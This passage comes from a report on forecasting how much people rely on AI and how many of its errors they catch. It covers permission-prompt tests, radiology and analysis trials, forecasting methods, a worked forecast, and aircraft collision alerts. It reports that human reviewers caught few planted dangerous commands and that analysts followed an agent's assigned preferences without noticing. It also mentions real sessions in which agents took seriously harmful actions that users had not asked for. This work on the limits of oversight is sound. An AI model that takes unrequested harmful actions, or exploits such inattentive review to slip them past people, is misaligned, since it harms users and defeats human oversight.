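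The table suggests that asking people to review the commands that the automated check allows would add little safety. The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the check allowed, but they would have stopped about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the check's. The dangerous commands that the check tended to miss were probably hard for people to recognise too.

The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands later in the session: about 17% of those that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The overall 13.6% therefore depends partly on when the commands appeared. If the pattern holds outside the study, someone who answers several hundred prompts in a day would catch closer to 5% for most of the day. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts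 may have clicked fastest from the start.

The test setting could have biased the result in either direction. Testers had no project of their own to protect and may have wanted to finish and get paid, which would make them less careful than a programmer whose company's database is at stake. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous. In real work, a harmful command, such as one that deletes files in the wrong folder, may look almost the same as a safe one.

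Anthropic also had a stake in the result, because it built the automated check and published the figures to explain why it was making the check, rather than prompts, the default. A low catch rate for people supports that decision, and the choice of planted commands could have favoured the check. But the bias would have to be very large for human review to be dependable. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still let through about 59%.

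Records of real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose the approval method themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The flagged sessions are also unlikely to be typical, and an AI model graded the harm.

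The experiment measured how people respond to permission prompts, but many commands never produce one. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, and nearly half of the active users of the command-line version have written rules that approve some commands automatically. Most of these rules are broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. If dangerous commands were equally common in all sessions, and users were as alert as the testers, the sessions without prompts would lower the catch rate from 13.6% to about 10%. The automatic rules would lower it further.

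These results also test the reference class suggested earlier for permission prompts. The drug alerts in Seoul gave a starting estimate of 46%, with a confidence interval of roughly 30% to 64%, and the testers' catch rate was less than a third of that estimate. The interval allowed for the small number of alerts but not for the chance that drug alerts were the wrong precedent. The Seoul doctors had written the orders themselves, while the testers had not written the commands. A forecaster who uses a single reference class should therefore make the range much wider than the statistical interval.

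### Analysts who followed a coin flip

Some decisions people share with an AI agent have no right answer. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) tested whether experts make such decisions themselves. Fifty professionals who estimate causes and effects from data each used Claude Code to analyse an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommended whether to extend or end the programme.

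The analysis involved four decisions with two defensible options each, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists along with the final recommendation. Analysts had to choose:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost
- whether to compare the farms' yields after adjusting for other differences or compare how the yields changed over time
- whether to assess all the cooperative's farms or only those enrolled in the programme
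- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option. The analysts did not know that the agent had an assigned preference.

They chose the agent's option 86% of the time on these four decisions. An analyst who paid no attention to the agent would have matched it half the time by chance, so the agent did not determine all of those choices. If a share f of choices followed the agent and the rest were unaffected by it, then:

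f + (1 − f) ÷ 2 = 0.86

This gives f = 0.72, which matches the trial's main comparison, where analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when their agent favoured it than when their agent favoured the alternative. The agent's preference also influenced analysts who had already taken a side on a decision, with an effect of 53 percentage points on whether they switched.

These numbers measure deference, not error, because both options were defensible. Agreeing with the agent therefore wasn't overreliance as defined at the start, which requires accepting a wrong output. An 86% deference rate also doesn't imply a 14% catch rate, because an analyst who accepts a reasonable suggestion might still object to an indefensible one. Deferring could even be sensible, since an analyst who thinks two methods are equally good loses nothing by using the one the agent chose.

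The coin flip also rules out analysts' existing preferences as an explanation for the 72-point difference. If most of them would have measured yield per hectare when working alone, that preference would have been equally common in both groups. The comparison does not show how many analysts chose a different analysis from the one they would have done without AI. In the extreme case where every analyst would have chosen the same option alone, following the coin flip would have changed the choice about half the time.

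The effect on the final recommendation is less certain. The two preregistered estimates were 17 and 23 percentage points, and either could be due to chance with so few participants. But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent may have influenced the recommendation mostly indirectly, through the earlier choices of what to measure and how.

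Little of this would have shown up in the analysts' own accounts. Afterwards they could recall nearly all of their decisions, and over half felt they had contributed more to the recommendation than the agent had. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The Transmitter describes a similar result from before AI agents, in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The altered prices influenced the estate agents' valuations as much as the students', but the students admitted it and the estate agents largely denied it. Asking staff to write down their reasons for each decision is therefore unlikely to reveal how much the AI contributed.

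Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) presents the trial as a test of the usual assumption that experts still make the decisions that matter. The trial was small. Two of the three researchers work at the company whose agent the analysts used, and the third was in its fellowship programme. The cooperative was also fictional, and an analyst who had spent years with real farmers might have firm views about which farms to count and would presumably be harder to sway.

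However, the trial may understate how much relying on AI makes separate analyses agree. The researchers assigned the preferences at random, which pushed different analysts in different directions. Outside the trial, many analysts use the same model. If that model favours one method, it will push them all towards it, and their analyses will agree more than the evidence justifies.

### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

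People can also pay too little attention to AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists sometimes saw only the X-ray and sometimes also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI system's predictions or both. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, since most of the conditions being assessed have no definitive test.

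By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' assessments about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average, and only 48% of the radiologists improved. Seeing the clinical history made them slightly more accurate.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source of information. Their model works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

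Log-odds after seeing the AI = b × strength of the AI's evidence + d × log-odds from own reading

The strength of the AI's evidence is the logarithm of how likely the AI's prediction would be if the patient had the condition, divided by how likely it would be if the patient did not. Someone who combined the AI's evidence and their own reading correctly would give each a weight of 1. Radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI's evidence (b) and 0.88 for their own reading (d), so they gave their own reading more than three times as much weight.

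Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of having a condition, and the AI makes a prediction that is nine times as likely for patients who have it as for those who don't. If the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's, the odds should rise from 0.25 to 2.25, which is a 69% chance. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would put the chance at only about 34%.

If that had been their only mistake, the AI would still have helped, though less than it could have. But the radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as an independent second opinion, although it was based on the same X-ray. If the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow that worries the radiologist, it adds very little. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists tended to raise their own estimates in cases where correct reasoning would on average have lowered them. Their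 accuracy improved when the AI gave a condition a very low probability and fell when its prediction was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

The average weight people give an AI is therefore a poor guide to where relying on it will do harm. The same radiologists could give the AI too little weight overall and still make errors because of it in particular cases. Their opinion of the system would not have helped a forecaster much either. Only 16% said they thought the AI was inaccurate, even though they gave it so little weight.

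The experiment provides limited evidence of how often people catch AI errors. The researchers did not plant errors, and the radiologists reported probabilities on a slider and recommended follow-up without affecting any patient. The AI system was an academic model from 2019. Radiologists might give more weight to a much better system, though those in the experiment had already seen material showing that this one performed at least as well as specialists.

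### Aversion and appreciation

Agarwal and colleagues compare their result to algorithm aversion, a term that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced in 2015. In the 2015 experiments, participants bet on forecasts from either a statistical model or a person. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, including some mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the person.

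In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported an effect they called algorithm appreciation, which seems to be the opposite of algorithm aversion. Participants made numerical estimates, received advice and then revised their estimates. They moved further towards the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. The preference was weaker when participants had to choose between the algorithm's answer and their own, and experts gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did.

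Differences between the studies help reconcile their findings. Aversion appeared among people who had seen the algorithm fail, which Logg and colleagues' participants generally had not. Reliance also depends on whether the alternative to the algorithm is a stranger's opinion or the person's own. The radiologists fit this pattern reasonably well, since they were experts comparing the AI's reading with their own.

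A forecaster might therefore expect people to follow a new system readily at first and pull back after noticing a mistake. But people who never notice the mistakes have no reason to pull back, and most of the testers who approved a dangerous command would have kept working without knowing they had done so. A forecaster also can't infer how often people catch mistakes from algorithm aversion or appreciation, because both describe how readily people follow advice in general.

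The difference between the radiologists and the testers is probably explained more by what they had to do to accept the AI's output. The radiologists had to produce a number for every case, so they needed a view of their own. The testers only had to click, and approving was the quickest way to get back to work.

### What raises and lowers the catch rate

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images for a target object. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Tests with many planted errors therefore tend to overestimate the share of errors people catch in real work. The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw a wrong suggestion in nearly a quarter of cases, and the dermatologists in a fifth. The test of permission prompts, with one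 dangerous command per session, was more realistic in this respect.

Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the volunteers in the 1993 simulator also became less watchful when the automation was constantly unreliable. They stayed alert when its performance kept changing. This is awkward for developers, since customers prefer a system that performs consistently.

Reviewers' performance declines within a single sitting. The simulator volunteers fell behind after about 20 minutes. In a more recent driving simulation, people watching for hazards from a partly automated car detected fewer of them as a 40-minute drive went on. Ancker and colleagues looked for a different process among clinicians, a slow loss of interest over months, and did not find it, so a forecaster may need to allow for one and not the other. A trial with ten-minute sessions could miss the decline within a sitting,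 even if the trial ran for a year.

People also catch fewer errors when they have other tasks to do. The simulator volunteers missed failures when they also had to steer and manage fuel, but detected them very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. This suggests that a dedicated reviewer will catch more errors than a programmer who is trying to finish something else. But the drivers in the 40-minute simulation, whose job was to monitor, still got worse at it and reported a high workload. A dedicated monitor may therefore help for a while without solving the problem.

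Expertise offers only limited protection against wrong AI output. In Dratsch's study, the most experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the least experienced, but they still missed more than half. Agarwal and colleagues report that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists would benefit from AI. Skill can even be a disadvantage. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammography readers in which the six most skilled found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. Six people are too few to support a general rule, but one plausible reason is that the best readers can find more of the cancers the tool misses, so relying on it hurts their accuracy the most.

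Employers often try to improve checking by making someone accountable for the result. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested this with airline-style scenarios in which pilots flew with automated systems that sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would be accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, so it may just reflect that careful people tend to feel accountable. Agarwal and colleagues offered some of their radiologists a bonus for accuracy and also saw no significant difference. These results give forecasters little reason to expect that reviewers will catch more errors because they have to sign their names.

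When explaining their decisions, pilots in the same study also tended to remember warning signs that had not been there. Interviews after an incident can therefore make people's checking look more thorough than it was.

People may also be less likely to accept an AI's answer if they record their own first. In a 2022 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. Agarwal and colleagues, however, found no evidence that the order affected diagnostic quality. Both results could hold if answering first leads people to catch more of the AI's wrong answers but also to reject more of its right ones, to a similar degree.

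Having people answer before they see the AI's output is also impractical for most delegated work. A radiologist can read a scan before looking at the AI's opinion, but a programmer who had to write the code first would have no reason to use an agent.

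## Methods for forecasting reliance and how well they have done

Catch rates vary so much between experiments that a forecaster can't look one up for a new system. The forecaster can start with an estimate from past decision aids, but has to improve it with other evidence. Surveys, expert panels and usage logs mostly help forecast how many people will use a system (u) and how much work they will hand over to it (h). To estimate the catch rate (c), a forecaster needs a model of individual decisions, simulated users or, best of all, a pilot with planted errors. Usage logs come last because they don't exist until people have started using the system.

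### Asking firms about their plans

The easiest method is to ask people what they intend to do. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI and whether they expect to in the next six months, and it publishes the answers. In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, Highfill and Samuels compared firms' plans with what they later did for 2023 to 2026. On average, planned use came within 2 percentage points of actual use, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, though accuracy varied greatly between industries.

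An average miss of up to 2 points is large given how slowly adoption was rising. According to figures from Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. That is about 1.6 points every six months, so always predicting no change would have been about as accurate.

Firms' plans are more useful for spotting changes in how fast AI use is growing. In August 2024, the share of firms expecting to use AI began to climb while actual use stayed on its old trend. About six months later, actual use began to grow faster too. A forecaster who only extrapolated past use would have missed the acceleration.

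Firms' plans also predicted AI use well after the Bureau broadened its question in November 2025. The table compares four forecasts that someone could have made that month, when 17.3% of firms used AI. The two trend forecasts use Allen's figures for the year to September 2025, when adoption as measured by the older question grew by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%.

| Forecast made in November 2025 | Share of firms using AI six months later |
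|---|---|
| No change | 17.3% |
| Same rise in points as the year before | 19.3% |
| Same percentage growth as the year before | 22.4% |
| Firms' own plans | about 21% |
| Reported for the second quarter of 2026 | just over 21% |

One good forecast is little evidence that firms predict AI adoption well, and their earlier forecasts were worse. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. Adoption then exceeded their plans for a while. Highfill and Samuels describe a learning curve, but firms first overestimated adoption and then underestimated it, so a forecaster can't correct for the error by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

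Forecasts for a single industry are less reliable. Only about one firm in ten answers the survey, and Goldschlag puts the standard error for an industry at 1 to 3 percentage points. Finance firms expected their AI use to rise by about 3 points in six months, so the error could be as large as the expected increase.

A firm's plan to use AI is also weak evidence of how much it will let the AI do. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked 121 people which of three AI advisers they would use for various personal tasks. People chose none of them 12% of the time when the adviser would only be consulted, and 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical, so neither figure predicts behaviour well, but a survey that covers only "using AI" will miss the difference between consulting an AI and letting it act.

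### Asking people what AI does for them

People seem to be worse at judging how AI affects their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen programmers did 246 tasks on large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The trial randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The programmers predicted AI would shorten the tasks by 24%, but it lengthened them by 19%. After the trial, they still believed AI had shortened the tasks by 20%.

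The trial measured time rather than reliance, but people delegate more to an AI system when they think it performs well. A programmer who believes that a tool cuts the time their work takes by a fifth, when it actually increases it by a fifth, has no reason to use the tool less.

The slowdown finding is out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of whom had been in the first. AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18% for those ten (confidence interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the newcomers (15% shorter to 9% longer). METR thinks both figures probably understate the benefit, because many programmers refused to take part or held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most.

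The programmers' refusals to work without AI may be the most useful result for forecasting reliance. METR offered to pay them $50 an hour for tasks they chose themselves, if they did about half without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which METR had ruled it out. This is evidence of how attached people had become to the tools, and it doesn't depend on whether they could judge their own speed.

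Programmers' predictions had some value. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimates that AI shortened tasks by about 12% where programmers had expected to save a lot of time, compared with 6% overall. People may therefore know roughly which tasks suit AI even if they misjudge how much it helps. A forecaster could use such predictions to rank tasks by how likely people are to delegate them to AI.

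Surveys are popular partly because trials cost so much. METR paid the 16 people in its first trial $150 an hour for roughly 490 hours of work, or about $74,000 in total. For a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) paid about 70% of them an average of $200, or about $49,000 in total. The median respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers instead, because their view may be less biased.

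### Expert panels

Forecasters can consult expert panels, often for free. Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run a monthly survey of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Most of its questions about adoption concern 2030 or later, so few of its adoption forecasts can be checked yet.

Experts have forecast the share of American working hours in which people use generative AI, and their forecast for 2025 can now be checked. The share was about 4.1% in November 2024. The median expert expected 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030, according to the prediction-market page *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?* The 2025 figure was 5.7%, by the estimate Todd used to score forecasts. The median forecast was only 1.7 percentage points too low, but the experts had expected no growth in a year when the share rose by more than a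 third.

For 2030, experts forecast 18% and the public forecast 10%. Starting from 5.7%, use would have to grow by about 26% a year for five years to reach the experts' figure, or about 12% a year to reach the public's.

Before the results of METR's first trial came out, economists and machine learning experts predicted how much AI would change the programmers' speed. They had details of the trial's design, and METR offered up to $50 for an accurate answer. The economists predicted that AI would cut task time by 39% and the machine learning experts predicted 38%, but AI increased it by 19%. Two groups with different training made almost the same mistake, so agreement among experts is weak evidence that they are right. The Forecasting Research Institute also finds that economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists give much the same forecasts about AI.

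The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier tournament has a longer record. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that 169 people had answered in 2022, and found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, language models went on to reach scores on three benchmarks that experts had given a 21% to 44% chance and superforecasters a 7% to 20% chance. These questions were about capability, though, so similar accuracy on them doesn't show which group would better predict use.

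A badly worded question can make even a good panel's forecasts misleading. The institute asked its experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" could think rapid progress very unlikely. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed out the mistake.

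A developer could ask a panel of a dozen people who manage reviewers to estimate the catch rate for a particular product, then score their estimates against a pilot before trusting them with other forecasts.

### Models of a single decision

Some researchers try to predict whether a particular person will accept a particular recommendation. The simplest models work with the odds of acceptance:

Log-odds of accepting = k + p × belief that the AI is right − s × confidence in one's own answer

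Here k reflects the person's general readiness to accept, and p and s are weights that researchers estimate from an experiment. With the weights from the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, each additional ten points of belief in the AI multiplies the odds of delegating by 1.21, and each additional ten points of self-confidence multiplies them by 0.86. Suppose a user delegates half of their tasks of a certain kind. If their belief in the AI rises from 60% to 90%, the odds rise by a factor of 1.21³, or 1.77, and the user delegates 64% of the tasks. If their self-confidence also rises by 30 points, they delegate 53%.

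The model takes people's beliefs about a system as input, but before release nobody has beliefs about it to measure. A forecaster can start with people's beliefs about a similar product and model how they change with experience, but each step adds error. The model also needs a lot of data. Biswas and colleagues used 7,200 decisions.

Most workplaces don't record what a person would have answered alone. In 2022 Heliodoro Tejeda and colleagues published a model that infers this. The model uses how people classify images without help to estimate how likely they would have been to get each image right alone, then uses that to estimate how much they rely on the AI when its answer is shown from the start. Its estimates closely matched the behaviour of people who answered before seeing the AI's answer. A forecaster could use a model like this to analyse a pilot without making everyone answer twice.

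High overall accuracy can be misleading. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so a model that always predicts approval is right 97% of the time, but it also predicts that users never catch an error. Evaluations should therefore measure separately how well a model predicts responses to wrong outputs. They should also test the model on new people and tasks, because it can do well by learning the habits of the participants it was fitted to.

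Evidence from laboratory tasks on predicting new people's choices is encouraging. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a language model trained on more than 10 million choices by 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, it predicted the choices of people left out of the training data better than specialised cognitive models did, and it could also predict choices in some altered tasks. But choosing between two gambles is very different from reviewing a contract. Agarwal and colleagues had difficulty telling which radiologists would benefit from AI, which suggests that individual differences will be hard to predict in real work. A model of how pilots respond to collision alerts is a rare example of a response model that people have checked against operational records.

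### Language models as stand-in users

A developer can also prompt a language model to play the user. This costs very little, and the developer can run thousands of simulated sessions before recruiting any participants.

Simulated people are fairly good at reproducing attitudes and the direction of experimental effects. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate participants in 70 American survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, though GPT-4 tended to exaggerate their size. In the same year, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and simulated each of them. The simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as well as the people themselves did when asked again two weeks later. In economic games, where people had to make choices, the figure was 66%. The lower figure is more relevant to forecasting reliance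 because reliance is a behavior.

Averages can also hide a lack of variety. James Bisbee and colleagues found in 2024 that ChatGPT's simulated survey answers varied less than real ones and changed with the wording of the prompt. A forecaster who used the simulated answers would get too narrow a range and might miss the minority of users who approve everything.

For catch rates, the most serious problem is that the model has more knowledge than the people it simulates. In 2023 Gati Aher, Rosa Arriaga and Adam Kalai used language models to simulate people guessing quantities such as the melting point of aluminium. With the larger models, many of the simulated people gave exactly the right answer. Simulated users also may not get tired or forget things as real users do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while most people can recall about seven.

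Anthropic's test of permission prompts suggests how large the resulting error could be. Its automated check, itself an AI model, stopped more than six times as many dangerous commands as the human testers did. This wasn't a test of simulation, because the check was designed to detect danger rather than imitate a distracted programmer. But an AI model standing in for people would give a catch rate several times too high if it used even some of its own ability.

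Newer models may be better at simulating people who know less than the models do. Until someone shows this for reviewing AI output, simulated users are less suited to estimating the share of errors people will catch than to finding confusing instructions in a pilot or guessing which of two screen designs will lead people to check more carefully.

### Pilots with planted errors

A pilot with planted errors measures the catch rate directly. It takes weeks and costs much more than a simulation. The main difficulty is making it resemble ordinary use.

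The errors should come from the system's real failures, in roughly the proportions in which it makes them. If a coding agent mostly deletes the wrong file, a pilot full of misspelled variable names will reveal little about whether reviewers catch those deletions. Each error should appear at a random point in the work. The developer also needs to make the errors harmless, as Anthropic did by changing only the text of the command on the screen. Recording whether the reviewer opened the output, noticed the error and acted helps, because a failure at each step has a different remedy. Counting the correct outputs that people reject is just as important, because otherwise someone who rejects everything will look like a perfect reviewer.

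A pilot takes many hours of review when errors are rare. If one action in a thousand is wrong, people have to review 60,000 actions to encounter 60 errors. At ten seconds an action, that is about 167 hours of work. With one error in 50, the work takes about eight hours, but people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. One compromise is to use two error rates, say one in 20 for half the reviewers and one in 200 for the rest, and measure how much the catch rate falls.

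It is also tempting to show each person many errors, but this gives less information than it seems to, because one careful person may catch all of them and one careless person none. Statisticians correct for this with a formula:

Effective number of errors = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the total number of planted errors, m is the number each person sees, and r is the correlation between results from the same person. If 20 people see three errors each and r is 0.2, the 60 errors give about as much information as 43 independent ones. Someone who spots one planted error may also start looking for more. Anthropic avoided both problems by showing each of its 1,053 testers a single dangerous command, but few developers could afford that many testers.

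Like Anthropic's testers, paid participants may check more than customers would because they are being watched, or less because they have nothing at stake. A developer could measure the effect of being watched by telling only some participants that the study is about checking.

A pilot's results also depend on who agrees to take part. METR cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour between its two trials and thinks this contributed to the refusals. A pilot that asks people to work more slowly than usual could lose those who delegate most. They may also be the ones who check least, in which case the pilot would overestimate the catch rate.

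Few published studies seem to compare the share of errors people catch in a pilot with the share they catch in later use. The two may differ, as mammography software did well on test images but not in American clinics. Still, a pilot is the only one of these methods in which forecasters can observe people missing the errors in question.

### Extrapolating usage logs

Once people are using a system, its supplier can extrapolate from the logs at almost no cost. Logs cover far more people and tasks than any trial, and they record what users did rather than what users say they did. They are good for forecasting u and parts of h (such as how often users turn on automatic approval) over the next few months.

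Trends for large groups can be smooth. The FRED Blog shows that the share of American workers using AI and the share of working hours assisted by it have both risen steadily. These figures come from a survey rather than logs, but estimates for small groups are erratic in both. In FRED's series for farming, fishing and forestry workers, AI assisted 12.9% of working hours in the second quarter of 2025, then 1.1%, 7.9%, 1.1% and 4.9% in the next four quarters. Someone who predicted that each quarter would match the one before would have missed by 7.3 percentage points on average, when the average level was only 5.6%. For a small group, it is sensible to pull the estimate most of the way towards the average for all workers.

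Forecasts based on logs also fail when the users or the product change. The longest turns in Claude Code had been getting longer for months when an influx of new users ended the trend. A new default setting can end a trend in a day. The time a task takes is also becoming hard to measure from logs. Some programmers in METR's second trial worked on other things while an agent ran, and couldn't say how long they had spent on each task.

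Before relying on a trend, a forecaster can test it by hiding the last six months of the log, predicting them from the earlier entries and measuring the error. The range around the real forecast should be at least as wide as that error. Neither the test nor the forecast provides a catch rate.

### A worked forecast

Suppose a developer wants to predict the share of a new agent's errors that users will catch. Past cases suggest about 30%, but they vary a lot. The developer can conveniently express this with a beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a proportion. Beta(3, 7) represents about as much knowledge as having seen people catch three errors and miss seven. Its mean is 30%, and under this distribution the true rate has a 90% chance of being between 10% and 55%.

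The developer then runs a pilot, in which people catch 21 of 60 planted errors. Updating a beta distribution only takes addition. The 21 errors caught go with the 3, and the 39 missed go with the 7:

Beta(3 + 21, 7 + 39) = Beta(24, 46)

The new mean is 24 ÷ 70, or 34%, with a 90% range of roughly 25% to 44%. Most of the evidence comes from the pilot, so a different starting estimate would have changed the result only slightly.

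That range covers the chance element in a sample of 60. It assumes that real users will behave like the people in the pilot, which is unlikely if the pilot sessions were short and the errors common. The developer can get a rough idea of both effects from experiments. In Wolfe's visual searches, the share of targets that people found was about 0.75 times as large when targets were rare. The overall catch rate of Anthropic's testers was about 0.8 times their rate early in a session. Applying both gives:

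34% × 0.75 × 0.8 ≈ 21%

These factors come from other tasks, and they may overlap, since people who have just approved fifty harmless commands are both tired and used to seeing nothing wrong. The forecast therefore has to be much less certain as well as lower. One way to do this is to count the evidence at a fifth of its weight, as if it came from 14 errors instead of 70. With a mean of 21%, this gives a Beta(3, 11) distribution, whose 90% range is about 7% to 41%.

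The choice of a fifth is a judgement, but it isn't excessively cautious. The drug alerts in Seoul suggested a catch rate of 46% for permission prompts, but the testers' rate was 13.6%. Even at a fifth of its weight, the Seoul evidence would have given a 90% range with a lower end of about 15%, slightly above the testers' rate.

The adjustment matters most if someone needs the catch rate to be above a certain level. For example, the chance that users will catch more than 30% of the errors is about 77% under the unadjusted forecast and about 20% under the adjusted one.

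### Scoring the forecast

To score the forecast later, the developer has to write down beforehand what counts as an error, what counts as catching it, which users are included and when the measurement will happen. Otherwise the developer can too easily decide afterwards that an error a user noticed the next day counts as caught.

The later measurement will also be a sample, so if users catch 9 of 50 errors, the true rate may not be exactly 18%. The logarithmic score, which allows for this, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the observed result, so higher is better. The table shows those probabilities for two possible results.

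| Result after release | Unadjusted forecast, Beta(24, 46) | Adjusted forecast, Beta(3, 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 50 errors caught | 1.6% | 6.7% |
| 17 of 50 errors caught | 9.0% | 3.1% |

If users catch nine, the adjusted forecast scores better because it gave that result about four times the probability that the unadjusted forecast did. If they catch 17, the pilot was accurate and the adjusted forecast scores worse because its range was so wide. A forecaster can't score well by always giving very wide ranges, or by giving narrow ones without evidence to support them.

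Yes-or-no forecasts can be graded with the Brier score. This is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the catch rate is below 30%, the 20% forecast scores 0.04 and the 77% forecast scores 0.59.

Neither score means much alone, so the developer should score a simple alternative the same way, such as the starting estimate of Beta(3, 7). If the forecast doesn't score better than the alternative, the pilot and the adjustments weren't worth doing. A single result also can't show whether the ranges are the right width. Over ten unrelated forecasts, about nine results should fall inside the 90% ranges, and a forecaster who gets only five is almost certainly overconfident.

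A forecast can itself change behaviour, so the written version should also state its conditions, such as one reviewer, the same default settings and the same model. If any of these conditions changes, the developer should leave the forecast unscored and make a new one.

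## Collision alerts in aircraft: a reliance assumption tested against records

Forecasters can rarely compare a prediction about reliance with years of real use, but they can for a collision warning system used in airliners. Its designers had to assume how quickly and how hard pilots would respond, and they put the assumption into the software as numbers. Radar stations then recorded what pilots did. The system follows fixed rules, so it isn't AI in the modern sense, but AI systems don't yet have a comparable record.

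### How the system works and what it assumes

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last resort for when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes how it works. Once a second, TCAS sends a radio signal to nearby aircraft, and their equipment replies with their altitude. TCAS uses the time each reply takes to calculate the aircraft's distance, then projects the flight paths forward in straight lines. If it predicts a collision within 20 to 48 seconds, depending on altitude, it alerts the pilots to look for traffic. If the danger remains 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision, it issues an instruction such as "climb, climb". The pilots normally switch off the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand.

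TCAS chooses between a climb and a descent by calculating the result of each. Both calculations assume that the pilot does nothing for 5 seconds and then accelerates up or down at 0.25 g until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. TCAS picks the direction that leaves the two aircraft further apart at their closest point. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

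Small departures from the assumed response make a large difference. Suppose an alert comes 25 seconds before an aircraft in level flight would meet another at the same height. A pilot who waits 5 seconds, as assumed, and then accelerates at 0.25 g takes about 3.1 seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The aircraft moves about 39 feet vertically in that time and 422 feet in the remaining 16.9 seconds, or about 460 feet in total. If the pilot waits 10 seconds, it moves only about 335 feet. In an example from Kuchar and Drumm, the TCAS target is a gap of at least 400 feet, which the slower pilot would miss.

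### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a DHL cargo jet and a Russian passenger jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had the collision-avoidance system TCAS. Errors at air traffic control had let them get too close, and 43 seconds before the collision a controller told the Russian crew to descend. Before the controller had finished speaking, TCAS told the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The DHL crew followed TCAS and the Russian crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

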